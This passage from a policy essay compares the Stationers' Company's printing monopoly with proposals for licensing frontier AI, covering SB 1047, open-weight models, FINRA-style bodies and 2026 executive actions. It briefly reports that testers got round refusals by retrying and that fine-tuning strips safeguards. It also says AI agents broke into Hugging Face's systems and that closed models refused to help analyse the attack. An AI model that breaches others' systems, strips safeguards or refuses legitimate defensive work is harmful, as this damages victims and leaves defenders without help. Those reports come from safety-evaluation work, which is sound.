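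Goldstein and Salib argue that the resemblance is misleading because the fixed cost matters only in proportion to the size of the market. A company can afford a $1 billion training run and perhaps $5 billion in running costs if the model brings in more than $10 billion in revenue. Matching the leaders a few months late is also far cheaper than leading. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and the following year DeepSeek trained V3, a much better model, for about a twentieth of that. Critics object that the figure for V3 excludes the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib reply that the figure for GPT-4 excludes research too, and that others can now copy what DeepSeek learned.

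They also doubt that AI companies benefit from network effects, as social media companies do when each new user makes the service more valuable to the rest. Developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, which depends more on good engineering than on having the most users. User data therefore gives the leaders less of an advantage than once seemed likely. Customers also prefer different models, so several can sell at once.

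Prices and turnover among the leaders support this view. OpenAI launched o3 at $10 per million units of input text and the more capable GPT-5, in August 2025, at $1.25. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the key invention behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Goldstein and Salib count about four companies at the frontier in early 2026. R Street's five or six leaders and Mozilla's four-month gap for open-weight models also suggest close competition. The counts and the gap measure technical performance, though, and a company can match the leaders on tests without winning many customers.

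Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, look at everything needed to supply AI, including chips and data centres, and see a concentrated industry. By their figures, Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for AI chips, and three companies dominated cloud computing. They doubt that freely available models can fix this, since anyone who runs one still has to buy or rent the hardware. They want the government to intervene early, for example through rules against discriminating between customers.

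Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, and accept that those markets look more concentrated. The two accounts are therefore largely compatible, since competition among models can be fierce even if every developer depends on the same few suppliers.

If Goldstein and Salib are right that low-cost followers keep model prices down, critics of licensing have a stronger case, because a fixed licence cost would hurt those developers most. A licence that covered them could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, but a licence confined to billion-dollar training runs would not affect them. Many supporters of licensing think the industry is already an oligopoly and that a licence would change little. That may be true at the frontier, but it does not justify setting the threshold low enough to cover the followers.

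In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, Zhang (2024) calls licensing unnecessary and harmful to competition. He is concerned with risks such as bias and misinformation, which he thinks rival chatbots and other sources of information can partly correct. Competition would not correct the harm from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because one such model is enough to cause it even if its rivals are safe.

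### Unenforceable and still a barrier

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI licences were unenforceable and that they would stifle competition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it very hard for both claims to be true, except in the case of a law that harms some developers without stopping enough of them to make anyone safer.

That exception is more plausible than it sounds, because developers differ in how much they have to lose. A start-up that wants investors, business customers and an office in San Francisco can't train an unlicensed model, but an anonymous group or a developer in a country without the law can. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies behave well towards the FDA partly because they will need its approval for their next product. An ambitious AI start-up would have the same incentive, but someone who planned to release one model and disappear would not.

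One of Mowshowitz's readers compared the result of licensing to that of restrictions on opiates, which reduced legal use and probably total use but pushed many people into buying illegally. Stuart London had both secret presses and protected master printers. The master printers still benefited, because a bookseller with a shop and a reputation could not safely rely on a secret press for his ordinary business. Licensed AI companies would benefit in the same way if banks and hospitals refused to use unlicensed models.

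Both claims are stronger when training is cheap. A billion-dollar run needs a huge data centre, and Carpenter and Ezell think the companies that supply the computing could detect it. A government could probably enforce a licence for a run that size, and the licence would add little to the cost of entry. A $5 million run is much easier to hide, and the same licence would be ruinous for anyone who obeyed the law. Kapoor and Narayanan can therefore be right on both points about cheap models, while Mowshowitz's objection holds at the frontier. As training costs fall, more and more of the models above a capability threshold would be cheap ones, unless the threshold is updated.

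## What licence conditions would do to open-weight models

A subsidy could help a small developer pay for a licence, but an open-weight developer could not meet some licence conditions however much money it had. Even Meta cannot switch off a model that other people have already downloaded. If a licence required developers to be able to switch off every copy of their models, only companies that keep their weights private could hold one.

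### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what its customers ask for. It can block dangerous requests with a separate filter, ban a customer, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can then copy the model, share it and run it on private computers where nobody can watch them.

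An open-weight model keeps one safeguard, which is its training to refuse harmful requests. But users can often undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. Even that may be unnecessary. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused when AISI tested it on hacking tasks, and the testers got round this by trying a few more times.

The table sorts the usual licence conditions by whether an open release can meet them.

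| Condition | Can an open release meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | Yes | Nobody else has the model yet |
| Published safety plan, yearly audit | Yes | These concern the developer's own conduct |
| Incident reports | In part | The developer hears only about incidents that others disclose |
| Risk assessment and outside tests | Only before publication | A bad result afterwards cannot stop people using the model |
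| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Only before publication | Users can remove it later |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Only before publication | Afterwards there is nothing left to steal |
| Monitoring and banning users | No | The developer does not know who they are |
| Repairing every copy | No | The developer can offer a better version, but nobody has to install it |
| Shutdown or withdrawal | No | The copies are on other people's computers |
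| Responsibility for modified versions | Not if this means a guarantee | The developer can test likely changes but cannot foresee them all |

The English print licence would have suited open-weight models better than most modern proposals do, because the censor decided before publication and did not require the printer to control copies after selling them. Altman and Amodei wanted powers to revoke a licence or reverse a release. Those powers could stop an open-weight developer from publishing its next model, but people would keep using the one already released.

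### California's SB 1047

California came close to imposing several of these conditions in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million worth of computing to train. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) said that he had personally rejected requiring developers to get a state licence before release.

The June version of SB 1047 came close to a licensing regime. Amendments by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required developers, starting in 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) nevertheless denies that the bill created a licensing regime. The final bill replaced the certificate with a yearly audit.

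The duty to be able to shut a model down alarmed open-source developers most. An early text defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. It made an exception for models released under certain standard licences, but the California Chamber of Commerce found the wording hard to interpret. Wiener insisted in May that the duty ended once a developer had open-sourced its model. The California Legislature eventually wrote this into *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which limits shutdown to models and copies "controlled by a developer".

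Cloud companies also had to be able to shut down whatever a customer was training or running if that customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Someone running a downloaded model on that scale could therefore still have lost access to the rented computers, though not to the weights.

Modified copies were a harder problem because the developer's duty of care, unlike the shutdown duty, was not limited to copies under its control. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any "derivative" would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.

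Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains why the bill could have worried Meta's lawyers. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse dangerous requests, but it probably can't stop someone from removing the refusals through fine-tuning. Meta might have been able to comply only by keeping the weights private. Some of the bill's supporters accepted this and thought the bill should work that way.

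The committee also had doubts about holding developers responsible for models that others had fine-tuned. Its version of the bill made the original developer answer for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that brought a model under the bill. The committee cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. It also cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On these rough figures, a user could alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much text as it had learned from. The committee said it was not clear that anyone could guarantee a model's safety across such a range of fine-tuning.

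### The August amendments and the veto

In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsors, describes two other changes that mattered to open-source developers. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties under the bill. The original developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the person who caused the harm.

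Read literally, the final bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which excluded the cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards. Meta probably would still have risked liability for such copies, because the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and a court could have found that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

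A week before the amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three supporters of open-source AI, told Wiener that developers could not certify what strangers would do with their models. They compared this to making a word processor's developer promise that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak, because a word processor gives a kidnapper little help, and the amended bill applied only where a model made a material difference. Their complaint was fair against "assurance", which a developer cannot honestly give for every future version of its model, but it is much less persuasive against "reasonable care".

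Wu reports in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that opponents of the bill feared Meta and others would close off their models, leaving start-ups that could not afford to train their own with nothing to build on. Those start-ups would have been in much the same position as the printers of 1577, who owned presses but could not legally print the books that sold.

Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models", though it accepted that supporters who described the bill as a bare minimum were sincere. Wiener answered that nearly all open-source developers would have no duties, because the bill applied only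 to whoever trained a very powerful original model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor, 2024). But one of his objections was that the bill ignored smaller, specialised systems and so could create a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times: *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). A law that met this objection could have covered many more open-weight developers than SB 1047 would have.

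SB 1047 would almost certainly not have applied to three later open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese model released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a seventeenth of the bill's threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took even less, although newer open models may be larger. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark, its leading model of April 2026, private without any such law, so the start-ups' fear partly came true for other reasons.

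### Exemptions

OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have exempted projects below its threshold whether or not they published their weights, so an open-source project that crossed the threshold would have lost the exemption.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and business customers. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and let anyone use, change and share the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

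Any exemption for open models also depends on what counts as open. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face complained that the definition in SB 1047 left out many models whose developers publish the weights but attach legal or technical limits to discourage misuse. Under a narrow definition, developers can lose the exemption for taking such precautions.

### How close open models are to the frontier

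Both exemptions end at or near the frontier, so their value depends on how far open-weight models lag behind it. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time since closed models first reached the same level.

| Published | Measured by | Ability tested | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General, on an index of many tests | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General, on the same index | 4 months on average |
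| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up. Epoch found a longer lag in October, but it used different tests, so its result does not prove that open models have since fallen back. On general ability, the lag has been fairly steady at three or four months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, gives four to eight months.

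A licensing exemption for models below a fixed level of capability would cover open-weight developers only temporarily. If a law had required a licence for any model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, open-weight developers would have been exempt until June, when the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's set of 70 short tasks. A threshold based on longer simulated attacks might have given them a few more months, because GLM-5.2 only matched a model from the previous November on those.

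A threshold could instead move up with the frontier, so that it always covered only the few best models. Most open models would then stay exempt indefinitely. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital would still be dangerous after better ones appeared. The best argument for a moving threshold is that defenders get time to prepare. AISI describes open models' lag as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Whether four to seven months is long enough depends on how quickly hospitals and water companies repair their software.

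The lag could also grow. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later test gives some reason to doubt that they will. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found Kimi K3 the best open-weight model yet at hacking but still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

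A threshold based on computing power can miss capable open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 scores far higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index but took only about a quarter as much computing to train. Epoch estimates that this is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the model could get close to the frontier without triggering the Act's presumption of systemic risk. Open-weight developers therefore have more to fear from a capability threshold, such as the one Anthropic eventually wants, than from the computing thresholds now in force. A capability threshold is also the better measure of danger, so the conflict between safety and openness is real and not just the result of careless drafting.

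### Openness against control

The competitive benefits of open weights are large. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, explained that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, and DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months later. Even so, losing a competitor that charges a forty-fifth of the price would change the market more than any licence fee or delay discussed so far.

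Open weights also let customers keep their data on their own computers and rely on a model that the developer can't change or withdraw. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Manhattan Institute, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's requests for help in analysing the attack, so its staff finished the work on their own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Outside researchers benefit too, and some of AISI's own safety research requires open weights.

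The argument for restricting open models is that nobody can undo a release. A government that wrongly delays a model can allow its release later, but it can do very little after wrongly permitting one that helps people make biological weapons. This is a good reason to be strict about the first open model with a new dangerous ability, but a much weaker reason to block one that is no more dangerous than models people can already download, including foreign ones that a national licence cannot restrict.

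SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find in sources other than covered models. A developer therefore could not have defended releasing a model by showing that a rival's covered model already gave out the same information.

### Testing first, then publishing

The leading AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, including against Chinese companies that train models to imitate theirs. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection only to companies that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

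The plan resembles the Stationers' bargain in that companies would receive a legal privilege in return for a public service. But the Stationers' privileges stopped competitors from printing certain books, while this service would give competitors weights to build on. Companies could also refuse and keep all their weights private, so the plan depends on how much they want the antitrust protection. Von Thun's worry about a "safety cartel" applies to that protection.

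The institute admits that suitable models may be hard to find. Each would have to beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish and not reveal so much that it threatened the developer's business. If Chinese open models are four to seven months behind the frontier, an American company would have to publish a model newer than that or one unusually good for its age. If that model had dangerous abilities, the evaluators would have to stop its release, and the schedule would fail just when competition from China was strongest. Scheduled release is therefore most promising while models a few months behind the frontier are still fairly safe.

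Another approach is to limit the licensing agency's discretion. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should have the protections that speech gets, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the American constitution. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a film censorship case of 1965, the Supreme Court required such protections, none of which a London bookseller had in 1638: a censor must decide within a short fixed time, go to court to ban a film, prove there that the law does not protect it and get a prompt ruling.

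Rules like these would be particularly useful to open-weight developers, many of whom could not pay lawyers to fight a long delay. They would also make it harder for an agency to favour incumbents by leaving a competitor's application unanswered. But they would not help if the law required every licensed developer to be able to withdraw its model. The agency could then refuse an open-weight developer promptly, and a court would have to uphold the refusal.

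## Regulation by an industry body or by executive discretion

Deadlines and prompt court hearings protect a developer only if a statute creates an agency and sets rules for its decisions. In 2026 the Trump administration considered letting an industry body regulate frontier models. Meanwhile, the administration restricted several models and then negotiated their release in private. The English Crown had similarly policed the press through a guild and granted privileges to people it favoured.

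### Hassabis's plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argued that the industry should provide most of the money, because expert staff and large-scale testing are expensive.

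The body would choose a set of tests, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its release in the United States. The body would then be issuing AI licences, although Hassabis does not use the word.

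Foreign and open-weight models could face the same tests, while models below the thresholds would be exempt. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Hassabis does not explain what would happen to a developer that released a model that had failed the tests.

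Many leaders of the companies the body would regulate liked the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman endorsed it and that Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture nine months earlier, preferred it to direct government regulation. WLF (2026) lists Senator Dave McCormick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, among the supporters. Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

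Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected that the scheme was voluntary. He wanted a clear timetable for making it mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. The technology analyst Carmi Levy called the scheme a "self-serving roadmap". By contrast, Zuckerberg wanted less regulation, and reportedly complained to Trump about a national AI regulator.

When most of the companies that a rule would bind welcome it, they may expect it to be lenient or to hurt somebody else, and their support does not show which. The plan gives newcomers some cause for concern, because a body funded by the existing leaders would both set the thresholds and design the tests. Hassabis says the body would at first develop the tests in consultation with those companies, so the tests might suit their models better than a newcomer's. He wants the body to write its own secret tests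 eventually, which would reduce this problem. The plan does not limit how many developers can reach the frontier.

### What FINRA rests on

FINRA resembles a guild in that stockbrokers have to belong to it and fund it, and it writes their rules, inspects them and can expel them. But the SEC has to approve FINRA's rules and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Even within FINRA, a panel makes both the initial and the final decision, whereas most agencies use a single judge for the initial one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication*.

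FINRA also enforces laws that Congress wrote. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that it rests on nearly a century of securities law, and that federal courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. American constitutional law does not let a private body's rules bind an industry unless the government approves them. An AI body would have no comparable legislation to enforce. No federal statute specifies how safe a frontier model has to be, so the body's tests would in effect be the law. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that such bodies can only ever be one part of AI regulation.

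FINRA's record is disputed. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing. Better Markets expects an AI version without a similar agency's backing to be even weaker. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

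Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which looked at FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". In the first year FINRA labelled none, while SLCG found at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises on lawsuits over securities, so it is not neutral, but its possible bias does not easily explain why FINRA labelled no brokerages at all. Most of this evidence suggests leniency, especially towards large firms. It does not show that FINRA keeps small brokerages out, and the exclusion of small firms is what critics of AI licensing fear most.

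In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had not properly investigated dealers on its Nasdaq market who kept trading costs artificially high. The settlement brought more outsiders into the NASD's governance, and FINRA's board now has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC in November 2026 to let industry members hold the majority again. The source is a minor news site, but if the report is right, a safeguard that followed a scandal may last only thirty years.

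### Who pays, who appoints and who can appeal

The lawyer Mark Thomas suggested a FINRA for AI in April, three months before Hassabis did. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) works out many of the details that Hassabis leaves open. The table compares Thomas's version with the others, including a scheme for competing private regulators that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield helped devise.

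| Arrangement | Who pays | Who governs | Where a firm can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationers' Company | Members, partly through fees | Senior Stationers | No set route; printers petitioned the Privy Council |
| FINRA | Brokers | 12 public and 10 industry board members | SEC, then a federal court |
| Hassabis's body | Mostly the industry | Board with an independent majority; method of appointment not stated | Not stated |
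| Thomas's body | Companies that supply computing power, through a levy | Board with an independent majority | The board, the supervising agency, then a federal court |
| Regulatory markets | Each developer pays the regulator it chooses | Private firms with a government licence | Depends on the statute; a developer could also change regulator |

The levy on suppliers of computing power is the best idea in Thomas's plan. Suppliers would pass it on to all their customers, so the industry body would not depend on two or three leading developers for its income. He also wants the supervising agency to set the threshold, because existing members would gain by setting it to suit themselves.

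Thomas's method of appointment is less reassuring, because an independent candidate would need a majority of the industry members as well as a majority of the independent ones. He wants independent members whom the industry respects, but the rule would let the leading companies jointly block anyone likely to be hard on them. A start-up that trained a frontier model would at least get a vote in electing the industry's members, while foreign developers would not. Companies that offered open-weight models would follow rules set by the supervising agency and have no part in the body, although the public would pay for the testing of those models.

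Thomas expects the body to enforce its rules partly because members want their rivals scrutinised. The Stationers had the same incentive, and L'Estrange complained that they chased pirates and neglected sedition. AI developers could likewise press for strict enforcement of whichever rule hurt a competitor most, regardless of its effect on safety. The separate enforcement staff Thomas proposes would help because, unlike the Company's Wardens, they would not be inspecting their own competitors. The supervising agency could also step in if the body neglected its work.

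### Private verifiers

A government could also authorise several private organisations to check AI developers, so that no single body controlled entry. In 2019 Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let standards slip.

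Competition between regulators would protect newcomers better than the Stationers' Company did, because a start-up with a slow or hostile regulator could hire another. It could also make regulators too lenient, since developers could take their money elsewhere. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the crash of 2008, and many of those ratings proved far too generous. Anthropic's draft bill raised the same worry by letting developers pay their own evaluators. The government would therefore still need to be able to tell when a private regulator is failing, which is difficult if it lacked the expertise to regulate in the first place.

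In 2025, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a voluntary form of private regulation in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, the law would protect those developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

Shielding certified developers from some lawsuits is closer to the Stationers' bargain than it may look, because in both cases the state rewards cooperation with a legal privilege. Uncertified developers could still release models, but a small developer that could not afford certification would face lawsuits that its certified competitors would not, and investors would take that into account. The effect would depend on the price of a certificate and how often plaintiffs won such cases.

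California considered two bills along these lines in 2025. SB 813 would have had the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and an early version gave the developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 was more modest and would have set up a public register of AI auditors, mainly to let the state and the public see who was doing audits. In December 2026 Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote that California would soon begin designating and overseeing independent organisations that verify AI risks, and that an Illinois law would soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Neither scheme yet had a record from which to judge its effect on small developers.

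### The executive order of June 2026

While these ideas circulated, the federal government was already influencing which models the public could use. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next day. About three hours before the ceremony, he cancelled it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had telephoned him that morning to object that voluntary reviews could become a de facto licensing regime.

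The leaked draft let a developer ask the government whether its model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency would lead the classified testing that set the threshold. The developer could then give the government and "trusted partners" access before release, so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. The draft allowed 90 days for this. It also stated that nothing in this part authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

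The White House released the final order on 2 June. It kept the trusted partners and the statement that it created no licensing requirement, but shortened the voluntary access period to at most 30 days.

Under the order, a developer could refuse to take part without breaking the law, but the process could still give some companies an advantage. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, concede that helping to choose the trusted partners would let officials "pick winners and losers". A bank or security company on the list could repair its systems weeks before its competitors knew what the new model could do. Better Markets (2026) warned House Democrats in August that officials and contractors who knew that a model was unusually good, or had failed its review, could trade on that information before it became public.

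### The models of June and July

The government's actions against particular models had more effect than the order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | White House releases the order on voluntary review |
| June | Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models |
| About two and a half weeks later | The department lifts the restriction after negotiations |
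| Launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limits it to partners that the government has vetted |
| Week before 14 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 publicly after talks and tests with the Commerce Department |
| 14 July | Hassabis publishes his plan |

The Commerce Department cited national security in its order against Anthropic. Axios reports that the order froze the company's most powerful models overnight and that no established rules existed for getting them released. Axios also reports that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6, hoping to avoid similar treatment. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe the government's pressure on OpenAI as reported rather than official, so the evidence of coercion is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

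Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" that Washington needed something sturdier. The episode gave the leading companies a new reason to support a formal regulator, since a company that has lost its best product overnight may want written rules even if they cost it money. Critics who see every request for regulation as an attempt to exclude rivals should allow for this motive.

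In September the administration turned to voluntary promises. On the 29th, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord is self-regulation without the statute and supervising agency that give FINRA its authority. It also gives the signatories no legal privilege, so by itself it does little to keep other companies out of the market.

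### Whether this was licensing

The claim that the United States already licensed frontier models in the summer of 2026 rests on what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to release the model but limited it to customers whom officials had vetted, and opened it to the public only after the government had tested it and finished negotiating. This is very close to needing permission, although there was no application form. Anthropic had already released its model, so its case was more like losing a licence and getting it back.

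The administration answered that reviews were voluntary and that its order expressly ruled out licensing. That was true of the order, but the order could disclaim only powers that it might itself have created. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export-control law, and after that another developer would have been unwise to treat a request as purely optional.

The best argument for the administration is that it intervened against only two companies' models, for a few weeks each, and announced no general requirement. In practice, particular models needed its permission, but there was no published standard or timetable, so calling this a licensing system exaggerates how regular it was. Ramzanali and Lenhart borrow the term "presidential regulation" from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation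 by statute or through ordinary agency procedures.

A developer in this position resembles a printer who depended on royal favour. No printer in 1603 could look up a rule for who would get the almanac patent from James I, and no developer in June 2026 could look up a rule for getting its model released. Developers also could not be sure who would decide, because the head of CAISI resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. That may have been a sensible precaution against a conflict of interest, or a sign that the company was out of favour.

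The comparison fails on exclusive rights, because OpenAI's permission to release GPT-5.6 did not stop Google from releasing anything. The restrictions applied to two of the market leaders and gave their rivals a few weeks' advantage. If informal permission entrenches incumbents, it probably does so more slowly, by rewarding companies that know the right officials and can sustain weeks of talks. A start-up with one product and no office in Washington would be in a much worse position than Anthropic was, though so far no start-up is known to have faced such an order.

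### The courts and antitrust law

A developer today has legal protections that most printers lacked. When Robert Bourne asked for a trial at common law in 1586, the Star Chamber issued a decree instead. An American company can ask an independent federal court to overturn an agency's decision, and under Thomas's plan it could also ask a court to overturn the industry body's decisions.

These protections did little in the summer of 2026, because both restrictions ended through informal negotiation. This was partly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review of agencies, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Speed was probably just as important. If the monthly profit from a model halves every eight months, as in the earlier example, a delay of two and a half weeks costs about 5 per cent of the model's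 total profit. Waiting three months for a lawsuit to end would cost 23 per cent. A judge might have granted an emergency order sooner, but a company that expects to need the department's goodwill for its next model has another reason not to sue.

The president also has more control over the agencies than Congress intended. Thomas notes that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. An SEC that supervised an AI body would therefore answer to the White House. Thomas would let only the body's own board remove its members, which would protect them from the president but make it harder for voters to hold them to account. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends a self-regulatory organisation for AI, but notes that critics already call such organisations an "administrative state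 inside the administrative state".

Antitrust law is the other important protection. It normally forbids competitors to agree to limit output or keep out a rival. A coordinated slowdown of the kind Hassabis describes could easily violate it. Thomas wants Congress to make an exception for cooperation on safety. Until it does, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would protect them from antitrust claims.

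Parliament's exemption for printing patents in 1624 was so broad that it also protected the schoolbook trade. Congress could avoid that mistake by limiting an antitrust exemption to named activities, such as sharing information about dangerous capabilities, and leaving prices, release dates and dealings with smaller developers under the ordinary law. Under the Defense Production Act, an agreement among companies can take effect only if the Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve its purpose. The 1624 Act had no such safeguard, but this one depends on an official whom the president can dismiss.

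## How far the Stationers' case can count as evidence about AI

When Altman asked the Senate to license frontier AI in May 2023, he said the world faced a "printing press moment", a time of great benefits and upheaval. Critics turned the comparison against him, since governments had licensed the press too. But most write about censorship and say little about the Stationers' profits, which matter much more to the claim that licensing would entrench incumbents.

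### Who has made the comparison

Yandle, who devised the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, is one of the few critics to mention the guild. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (Reason, June 2024), he wrote that Elizabeth I had used something similar to Altman's licence when she assigned transferable printing rights to a member of the printers' guild. This sounds like a royal patent, which shut out competitors because it was exclusive, whereas Altman's licence would have been open to any developer that met the standard. Yandle also worries that OpenAI could gain an advantage by helping to write the standards that everyone else must meet, and this concern doesn't depend on the analogy.

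Lukianoff (2024), who runs the free-speech group FIRE, cited the printing press in *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024* to argue that attempts to reverse the spread of AI will fail. He also warned of a "government-empowered oligopoly that privileges a handful of existing players", but did not mention the Stationers, who would have been his best example. English history supports his claim that such attempts fail better for texts than for firms. Unlicensed pamphlets circulated throughout the period, but the caps kept many trained journeymen from opening their own shops.

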